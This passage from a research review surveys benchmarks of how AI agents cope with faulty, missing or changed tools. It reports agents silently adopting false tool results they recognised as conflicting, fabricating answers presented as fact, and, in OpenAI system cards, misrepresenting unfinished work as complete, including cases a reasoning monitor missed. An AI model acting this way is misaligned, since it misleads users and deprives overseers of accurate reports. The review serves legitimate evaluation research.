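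Two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, often noticed the conflict and had the correct value but reported the wrong number anyway. Yang and colleagues could read these models' full reasoning. In runs where the models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, the final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of the smaller model's runs and 96% of the larger model's, and it mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64%. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such runs, and the larger one did in 12 of 173. It is unclear whether other models behave the same way, because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and many runs had no summary.

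Larger models also adopt plausible wrong answers. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in 49% to 59% of the runs in which the false content reached them. Their override rates were 33% to 40%, but these figures are uncertain because each model ran each question only once. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

In a reading test with four answer choices, agents received a report from a second model that had read the document, and they adopted its false claim 94.7% of the time. This is the highest figure in the study but the weakest evidence about the agents' judgement, because they could not see the document themselves and it was sensible to trust the report. Without the report, the seven models chose the right answer only 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing, so many of the correct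 answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses.

According to Yang and colleagues, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) disturbs both the user's messages and the tools' replies, and mainly measures how much task performance falls. A fall in performance can't show whether an agent had the means to catch the false reply, which the override rate is meant to capture.

### Does a warning help?

Agents miss many faults that they could catch, and the evidence conflicts on whether telling them to look for faults helps. The warning in ToolMaze helped some models greatly, while Kraishan's instruction to check every result had no effect.

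This table gives the share of ToolMaze tasks that six of the nine models completed without and with the warning.

| Model | Explicit, transient | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75% → 65.25% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9.00% → 34.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.00% → 75.50% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6.00% → 25.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.00% → 71.25% | 12.00% → 25.50% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
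| GLM-5.1 | 60.00% → 66.25% | 8.00% → 14.75% | 8.50% → 17.00% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.50% → 48.50% | 4.75% → 11.25% | 4.75% → 8.25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.50% → 44.25% | 9.50% → 9.25% | 7.25% → 9.00% |

GPT-5.5's average score over the four fault modes also rose, from 31% to 44%. Chance can't explain the larger gains, because when Zhu and colleagues ran the fault-free tasks twice with the same ordinary instructions, no model's two scores differed by more than 3.5 points.

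Kraishan added one line to the instructions of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Overall fault detection rose by 0.6 points for the standard version and 2.5 points for the reasoning version, both within the range of chance. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Recovery and false alarms did not change.

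Kraishan's line asks for a check but does not describe what a fault might look like or what to do about one. ToolMaze's longer warning tells the agent that tools may return unexpected data, such as missing fields, unreasonable values or the wrong type of data. It adds that other combinations of tools may work, and that the agent should stop and report the failure if nothing does. It also includes a sample message about a tool that "returned corrupted data after retry".

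That is close to how ToolMaze awards points, because an agent recovers by retrying, switching or stopping. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents learning what the test rewards rather than noticing more errors. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 support this. Its success on transient explicit errors rose by 26.5 points, more than its gain on silent ones, even though an error message leaves nothing to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 5.5 points on explicit errors but 36.5 on silent ones, so the warning probably did improve its detection or its willingness to act on what it detected.

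The instructions without the warning also differ. ToolMaze's ordinary instructions require every fact to come from a tool call and forbid the agent from replacing a tool's result with its own knowledge. An agent that follows them closely has a reason to report a result it doubts. The warning keeps that rule but lets the agent question a reply, so it may partly undo that effect. Kraishan's ordinary instructions already direct the agent to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaves unexpectedly, so agents in that comparison had a hint that something might go wrong even without the warning.

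The two instructions also had different chances of working because the faults differed. ToolMaze's silent faults are designed to be detectable by common sense, but a number that Kraishan's injector has shifted by 30% can still be plausible, so an agent that looks harder at it may find nothing wrong. Kraishan's test was also small, with at most 96 silent-fault trials in each half, so chance could easily hide an improvement of ten points.

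Kraishan suggests another explanation for the contrast with the faulty calculator, where a disclaimer did help. The models in that experiment only had to judge one output, while an agent also has a plan to carry out, and a general instruction to check may have less effect in the middle of a long task. But task length alone can't explain the contrast, because several ToolMaze agents responded strongly to the warning even though their tasks took 5 to 15 steps on the shortest route.

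Yang and colleagues found effects between these extremes. They tested three instructions on six models: Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The table shows how often the agents adopted false content and, in brackets, how often they answered correctly when the tool worked.

| Instruction | Web search | Second model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
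| Compare results with your own knowledge and the task | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

All three instructions helped, but none produced a gain close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in ToolMaze. Labeling the search results did no better. The adoption rate was still 70.3% when the researchers labeled the false results as low-reliability and told the models to take this into account.

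The differences in wording, faults and scoring could account for the whole disagreement, but no experiment has separated them. They also don't explain why the same ToolMaze warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on transient silent faults by 36.5 points and left MiniMax-M2.7's unchanged. Kraishan tested the instruction on only one model family, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may just be as unresponsive to it as MiniMax-M2.7 is to the ToolMaze warning. Running both sets of instructions on both sets of tasks with the same models would settle much of the disagreement.

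Such an experiment should include runs in which every tool works, because suspicion has a cost. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in runs with a planned fault, so their results can't show how often it makes an agent reject good data. The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate for web search. Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption by 7.8 points when the results were false, and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when they were true. If a share *q* of results is false, the instruction does more good than harm only when

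7.8*q* > 3.3(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 0.30. Even this is generous, since it assumes that every agent that avoids the false answer finds the right one. Few people would keep using a search tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The instruction to check conflicting results with more tool calls looks like a better default, because it lowered adoption for all three tools without reducing accuracy when the tools worked. It does need a second source that is independent of the first, which an agent with only one faulty fuel gauge does not have.

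## Tools lost for good: finding another route, stopping or making up a result

When an airline's flight search disappears for good, an agent can keep retrying it, look for flights another way, or tell the customer that it can't find any. Retrying won't help, but the agent may not know that, because many error messages don't show how long the problem will last.

Suppose that one fault in five is permanent and that each retry clears any other fault half the time. After *k* failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

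0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ)

This is 33% after one retry, 50% after two and 80% after four. When to stop retrying also depends on the alternatives. An agent with a second flight search should switch early, because it loses little by switching even if the first search would have recovered. An agent with no alternative has more reason to try again, because stopping leaves the customer without a flight.

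### What a test has to guarantee

To judge fairly how an agent responds to losing a tool, a tester has to know whether the task can still be completed without it. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether an agent that stops has given up too soon or correctly recognised that it can't finish, or whether one that keeps searching is usefully persistent or wasting its time.

A tester can fairly easily show that another route exists by following it and checking the result, but showing that none exists means ruling out routes nobody has thought of. In Iannillo's 2025 tests, for example, agents sometimes got the right answer even though a tool had stopped working, because they could do the sums themselves. An agent that can run commands on a computer has many more ways around a missing tool. Reaching the goal by exceeding its permissions does not count as recovery.

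### Four thousand functions, one of them missing

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) guarantee two routes to every answer. They started from Spider, a public collection of questions paired with database queries, and kept those whose query contains another query. One function answers such a question directly, and two others answer it in steps. To list the staff who report to Shelley, for instance, an agent can call `function_987` with the name, or get Shelley's employee number from `function_985` and pass it to `function_986`. The function names don't describe what the functions do, so the agent has to read their documentation.

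The benchmark has 830 test questions and 4,450 functions, which the agent explores with a search tool. When the agent first tries a function that belongs to a correct solution, the test software disables that function for the rest of the run but leaves the other route open. The agent receives a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." Because the fault depends on which route the agent tries first, the agent can't avoid it by happening to start on the working one.

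| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 30.3 | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 28.8 | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 25.1 | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 22.1 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to form and carry out backup plans. But the fault also lowers accuracy by leaving the agent with fewer ways to succeed. Suppose an agent finds each of two routes with probability 0.8, independently, and always responds perfectly to the error. Without the fault, it needs only one route and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. With the fault, it has to find both, so its probability of success falls by a third, to 0.8² = 0.64.

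The results with fewer functions suggest that finding the second route is much of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers removed the search tool and put all the necessary functions in the prompt. With only those three functions to choose from, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy to the fault. When the prompt also contained about 80 irrelevant functions, it answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly with the fault, about the same as in the full benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 211 times with 3 functions and 510 times with 81. It never tried a correct function that it could see in 33% of the failures with 3 functions and 55% of those with 81.

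With the search tool, the right function never appeared in the search results in 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model. This category includes both poor searches and searches that the agent stopped too early, so it doesn't show how many agents never looked for a backup.

In these tests, Llama 3.3 succeeded more often when the remaining backup route needed several calls (49.5%) than when it needed one (30.0%). But the agent's first choice determined which route remained, so the two groups may contain different kinds of questions.

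Larger models answered more questions correctly, but they weren't clearly better at maintaining that accuracy when a function disappeared. Both sizes of Llama 3.1 and all four sizes of Qwen2.5 tested did worse with the fault. Adding hints to remove ambiguities from the questions reduced the relative fall in accuracy from 44.9% to 32.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 39.2% to 32.7% for Llama 3.3. All these models are now old, and none is a reasoning model, but newer agents also struggle with permanent faults. In ToolMaze, they recovered from only 38% of permanent explicit errors even with a warning, and a missing tool did the most damage in Kraishan's trials.

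### Three scenarios in Bench2Robust

Bench2Robust, the Amazon framework, applies the same idea to existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list which tools in each benchmark can replace one another, and their injector uses the list to set up the retry, switch and stop scenarios before each run. For a retry run, it blocks nothing. For a switch run, it picks a group of equivalent tools that the task needs and blocks one at random. For a stop run, it blocks every route to completing the task.

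During the run, the injector first checks each call against the list of blocked tools. A call to a tool on the list always returns a message that the tool is blocked. For any other tool, the injector picks an outcome at random, with a 26% chance of an explicit error and a 14% chance of a silent fault.

The limits on random faults don't apply to permanently blocked tools, so an agent that retries often enough could learn whether a tool is blocked or failing at random.

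In the switch scenario, the injector picks which tool to block before the agent chooses one, so the agent may start with the working tool and never need to switch. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by disabling whichever function the agent tries first.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by between 1.8 and 46.7 points. The table shows two of the sets: 114 shop-service tasks from τ²-bench and 200 function-calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard.

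| Model | Shop, clean | Shop, faults | Function calling, clean | Function calling, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 21.1% | 39.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 59.5% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% | 77.5% | 38.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% | 81.5% | 54.5% |

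A model's score without faults is a poor predictor of its score with them. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 score similarly on shop tasks without faults, but GLM-4.7 lost 31 points when faults were added and MiniMax-M2.5 lost only 9. These figures combine the effects of nine kinds of random fault with those of blocking, so they can't show how well any model copes with the permanent loss of a tool alone.

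The fault rate is also very high. Of 402 shop tasks, Qwen3-4B completed about 64% without faults, 53.2% when 5% of calls could fail, and 21.6% when 40% could.

Chen and colleagues gave the shop agents five spare tools, such as one that looks up a product by name instead of by number. With faults, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 20.1% to 31.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 33.3% to 39.4%. Some of the gain may come from encountering fewer faults rather than from switching tools, because one of the new tools fetches all of a customer's orders at once, leaving fewer calls where the injector can cause a fault.

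### Good at switching, bad at stopping

Success rates don't show what an agent did when its tool failed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, looked at that choice directly. In 300 of their cases, a model reads the record of a partly finished task in which an important tool has just returned an error. The researchers also provide a substitute for that tool. The model chooses only its next action, which falls into one of five categories:

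- **Replace:** use the substitute.
- **Alter:** use some other tool for a different action.
- **Retry:** call the failed tool again.
- **Refuse:** decline to continue.
- **Other:** anything else.

Sun and colleagues treat replacing the tool as the best response. They also wrote 100 cases where the task needs a tool they removed, so the model should refuse. The last column of the table shows how often it refused.

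| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Refused when a needed tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 74.7% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.7% | 22.0% | 7.3% | 29% |
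| InternVL3.5-38B | 57.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 33.3% | 7.0% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 30% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 37.7% | 38.3% | 15.7% | 18% |

Six models used the substitute about three times in four. No model refused in more than 2% of these cases, so the models rarely gave up when a substitute was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried far more than the others, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, because one retry is reasonable when an error might be temporary. The test ends after a single action, so it can't show whether the model would have switched to the substitute next.

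How well a model switches to a substitute tool is a poor guide to whether it will stop when no tool can do the job. Qwen3-VL-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the best at using a substitute, but they usually pressed on when the necessary tool didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Rankings based only on solvable tasks would therefore mislead a company that needs its agent to admit when it can't do a job.

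However, the two tests differ in more than the right answer. In the missing-tool cases, the model writes a complete plan before it acts and sees no error message, so it has to work out from the list of tools that an essential one is missing. A model that overlooks this while planning may still stop when it gets an explicit error message that a tool is gone.

### When every route is closed

Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that could not answer the question. Llama 3.3 often gave up before reaching the turn limit, while Qwen2.5 tended to continue until the limit stopped it. An agent can also end a run early with a wrong answer, so the number of turns doesn't show whether it stopped honestly.

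Even in solvable tasks, agents that reached the right answer took fewer turns than those that didn't. This doesn't prove that extra turns are useless, because hard questions take more turns and produce more failures.

Bench2Robust's evaluation leaves out the closed-route scenario. Chen and colleagues also chose not to reward stopping in training, because they feared this would teach agents to quit too early. That fear is justified, since an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a set of impossible tasks. A fair test has to mix impossible tasks with similar-looking solvable ones and report separately how often the agent stops on each kind.

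### Wrong answers presented as fact

An agent that neither finds another route nor stops may give the user a made-up result. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often this happens in RetryRealistic, their test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Each run starts in a fresh folder, and the agent can also do arithmetic and run any of 24 permitted commands. If the agent tries to open a file without permission, the refusal comes from the operating system, not a simulation script.

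Each of the 30 tasks needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls and has a planned alternative route. Of the nine kinds of fault, three (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) clear on half of all retries, while the other six persist. Each of the four agents made 525 runs with a planned fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the correct ones.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
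|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but presented a wrong answer more than three times as often. A company that looked only at correct answers would miss this difference.

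"Fabricated" here covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including ordinary mistakes that could happen without a fault, so the word is harsh for some of these answers. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent did the sum correctly but didn't notice that rows were missing, so the total was wrong even though the agent hadn't made it up.

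Fabricated answers were most common when a tool returned only partial data, at 38.3% of runs. The rate was 15.3% when the system denied permission, 13.2% when a service required a login and 6.1% when a database was locked. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model, but that conclusion depends heavily on the partial-data fault. The rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, which is narrower than the range from 6% to 26% across models.

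A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the reply matters. The researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only the reply the agent received. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Between the partial result and the message, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

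Agents rarely made up an answer after many failed retries. When faults were persistent, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. The comparison is uneven because partial data never looks like a failure, so runs with partial data always fall into the group with few retries. When the data was partial or garbled, agents mostly used it as they received it, repeating the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

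Honest failure was not always the best outcome either, because every task was supposed to have another route. When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and only 6.6% ended correctly. The agents may have given up too easily, or the planned routes may have been too hard to find for the test to count stopping as a mistake. The results for this fault fit the second explanation better, since even DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in just 9.7% of these runs and Kaynar and colleagues describe permission denials as nearly unrecoverable.

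### What checking the answer changed

The simplest remedy was to instruct the agent to report missing data and never invent a value. This lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% and hardly affected the share of correct answers. It worked when the fault produced an error message. After a permission error, for example, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent has no reason to apply the instruction if it hasn't detected that data is missing.

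Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has occurred, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent, up to five times per run. Before the agent submits its answer, the software makes up to four checks:

- If the answer contains no value that can be checked, it asks the agent to restate the result.
- If the answer is a sum, average or count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
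- It rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output.
- In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Most of the checks are ordinary code because an earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

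| Version | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% |
| Monitor without the language-model check of the answer | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% |

The monitor helped the weaker agents most, raising correct answers from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of that gain probably comes from the advice of a much stronger model rather than from checking the answer. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 points fewer fabricated answers but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones. Step reviews added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, when the agent itself took about 11 steps.

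With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted, because it is triggered only by errors and none appeared. The checks on the answer can't help much either, because the $32,000 in the example is the sum of the rows the agent received, and recalculating it gives the same wrong total. Catching the missing rows would require an independent count of how many there should be.

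### Laboratories' own tests

OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety testing of its models, include several tests of whether a model admits failure. When training GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. It then measured how often the model's answers were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or thought. With broken browsing tools, the rate was 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 61% for the older o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, the rates were 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for o3. The tests closely resemble the training, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of failure that the training didn't cover.

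Later results were mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every browsing call returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

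A developer can easily cause this problem by requiring a strict output format. If the prompt says to output only an integer, the model can't report that there is no image without breaking the format, and GPT-5.2 usually followed the format. A program that accepts only a number from an agent creates the same conflict, and reserving a value for "no result" would be an easy fix. The format explains only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when it was free to explain.

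The rise on coding tasks may be less alarming than it looks. Some of these tasks didn't match the code that the model had to work on, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model was making an honest attempt and not falsely claiming success. Whether such behavior counts as deception depends on the definition. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it adopted a stricter definition for its own impossible coding task after the card came out.

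OpenAI has also measured deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes such estimates, and OpenAI found a mix of higher and lower rates for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. These figures matter more to the average user than a test in which every tool is broken. But they are a poor measure of how a model behaves when a tool fails, because an average over ordinary conversations can hide a high rate in the few where something breaks.

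The GPT-5.6 card includes unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks in a test of whether a monitor model can detect another model's dishonesty by reading only that model's reasoning. The monitor did worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. In the cases it missed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be open about the problem. Its final answer could then present unverified work as complete. These results measure how well the monitor detected dishonesty, not how often it occurred. They also give testers a reason to grade the final answer, since an agent can notice a broken tool, plan to report it and still not do so.

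## Renamed parameters, broken web pages and pop-ups

Suppose the airline renames the `date` field in its flight search to `departure_date`. The search still works, but it rejects every request that uses the old name. When a tool has failed, an agent should retry, use a substitute, or stop and say so, but here it needs to change its request because retrying the old one is useless. Agents face similar problems on websites and phones when a button moves or a battery warning covers it. The task is still possible, and a person could usually adjust in a few seconds.

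### Tools that change their interface

Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household. In the original version, an agent reaches a drawer by calling `Go` with `receptacle` set to "drawer 1". In a later version, the tool is called `NavigateTo` and the parameter is `destination`. The old call still describes the same action, but the environment rejects it with "Invalid tool format". An agent that follows the current tool list has no difficulty, but an agent may pick up the old names elsewhere, such as from a saved plan or an outdated example. The error message doesn't identify which part of the call is wrong.

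Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, study changes that leave a tool's function intact. They treat an interface as a description *d*, a schema *s* (the names and types of the inputs) and a set *C* of tools that the model can see. Three operators, applied one after another, produce the drift:

Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

- **Description drift (δ_d)** adds outdated examples that use old field names.
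- **Schema drift (δ_s)** renames parameters.
- **Candidate-set drift (δ_c)** adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right tool.

In the household example, δ_s would rename `receptacle` to `destination`, δ_d would leave an example that still uses `receptacle`, and δ_c might add a second navigation tool. The table shows how each operator affects Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in 300 dialogues that each need a single tool call.

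| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Net loss in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Schema only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

The baseline score varied by three calls between runs, so the first two losses could be chance. Kraishan's renamed parameters also caused no clear loss, and Rabanser and colleagues found near-ceiling scores after small format changes. The distractor had a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Each of the 300 tasks originally came with only one tool, so the model did not have to choose between tools until the distractor was added. Adding one tool may have little effect on an agent that already has 20.

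Chattopadhyay and colleagues also applied a harsher mix, with three distractors, to 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. This mix turned 45 correct calls into wrong ones, compared with 22 in the main run on the dialogues. Of the 67 failures across both runs, 65 were invalid or incomplete calls, such as calls with no tool name, and the other two contained wrong values. None was a valid call to a distractor. The longer tool list therefore seems to have disrupted the small model's output more than it led the model to choose the wrong tool.

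Software can catch most such failures before the call goes out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues check each call for a tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If the tool name is missing, the software prompts the model to choose from the visible tools. It then shows the model the invalid call, the specific errors and a short summary of the tool, and the model writes one corrected call. The table compares this repair with two simpler remedies.

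| Tasks | Drifted interface | Second attempt | Told the call was invalid and given the tool names | Validation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dialogues | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| 200 Berkeley tasks | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

In the main runs, repair recovered 19 of the 22 calls lost in the dialogues and 33 of the 45 lost in the Berkeley tasks, and it broke none that had been correct. It also fixed 22 calls that the model had got wrong before the drift, so not all of the gain comes from undoing the drift. Repair added an average of about 3.5 seconds per Berkeley task.

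Repair also worked well for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which recovered 33 of its 38 lost calls on the Berkeley tasks. Llama-4-Scout recovered only 1 of 11, because it often gave no tool name. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to the drift, and its gain from repair could have been due to chance.

### Longer tasks and longer tool lists

Liu and colleagues found larger losses in tasks that need several calls. Their 201 tasks take an average of 4.4 calls, with about 26 tools to choose from. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the servers one change at a time, with instructions to preserve their existing capabilities. A judge model then gave each of twelve models a score out of 10 for how well it completed the tasks. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77.

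Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools or parameters made little difference. For the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third, but badly formed calls did not increase significantly.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, one call returned all the trains between the two cities. The new description of the departure field mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent followed this hint, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Every call worked, so the agent had no error to repair.

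Neither study shows whether agents notice a change. Each run starts fresh with the new tool list, so the agent has no old habits to unlearn. A lower score therefore means the new interface is harder to use. Liu and colleagues also wrote and selected their tasks using the original servers, which gives those servers an advantage.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with real past versions has the same weakness. GPT-5.4 scored higher on current servers (7.56) than on older ones (6.63), yet they take this as confirmation that server evolution hurts agents' performance. A simpler explanation is that tasks written for one version suit that version best.

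### Web pages that load badly

A web page can fail in ways that a tool call can't, for instance by appearing with half its buttons dead. WAREX, the proxy that Kara and colleagues place between browser and website, can add such failures to an existing benchmark without altering the benchmark's code or the agent's. They tested three kinds:

- **Network error:** the proxy waits ten seconds and then shows an error page.
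- **Server error:** the proxy replaces the page with a 500 error, the general code for a server problem.
- **JavaScript failure:** the proxy delays the page's scripts by ten seconds, so some images and buttons are missing or don't work.

A person would wait or reload the page, and Kara and colleagues expect an agent to reload it too. They ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on 660 WebArena tasks and 112 REAL tasks, which use imitation websites, and on 643 WebVoyager tasks, which use live ones. The table shows the share of tasks completed with and without an instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

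| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The agents generally recognised network errors but responded badly. They tended to report the task as infeasible immediately, and the average WebArena run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. WebVoyager's agent software redirects the agent to Google after an error, which probably explains why server errors did less harm there.

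As in the tests by Woo and colleagues, the gains show only that agents can follow advice about errors. In REAL, the instruction lengthened runs with network errors from 6.3 steps to 19.0 without increasing the number of tasks completed. The apparent fall in success is a difference of one task, from five to four. The WebVoyager result for server errors is uncertain because the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25%, but its table shows 11 points.

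The effect of slow scripts depended heavily on the software that controls the browser. Delays of more than five seconds hurt the WebArena and REAL agents, but WebVoyager's agent, which uses different control software, got worse only beyond 30 seconds. Its success rose by 2% with the ten-second delay. In REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, while GPT-OSS-20B, which can't see screenshots, reloaded them only 15 times. GPT-OSS-20B may well have missed the fault, because a page with dead buttons may look normal to a model that reads only its text.

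Websites and apps also change without failing. *OpenApps* (2025) offers thousands of versions of six simple apps, such as a calendar and a messenger, and compares seven agents on the same tasks across versions. Success rates for many of the agents varied by more than 50% between versions, and Kimi-VL-3B's ranged from 63% to 4%. An average over such different versions can't show which change lowered an agent's success rate. *WebPageBench* (2026) is designed to show this. Of its 87 altered tasks, 82 change exactly one control, such as a menu or button, while the request stays the same.

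### Pop-ups, crashes and detours on phones

On a phone, an interruption can change what the agent has to do next. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) injects interruptions into 152 tasks in eight real Android apps, including Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese map service Amap. Before each step, the test software checks the text on the screen against a set of rules. Under one rule, it opens a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location if at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" are present. The software redirects the agent to the settings if it accepts, and the app closes if it refuses.

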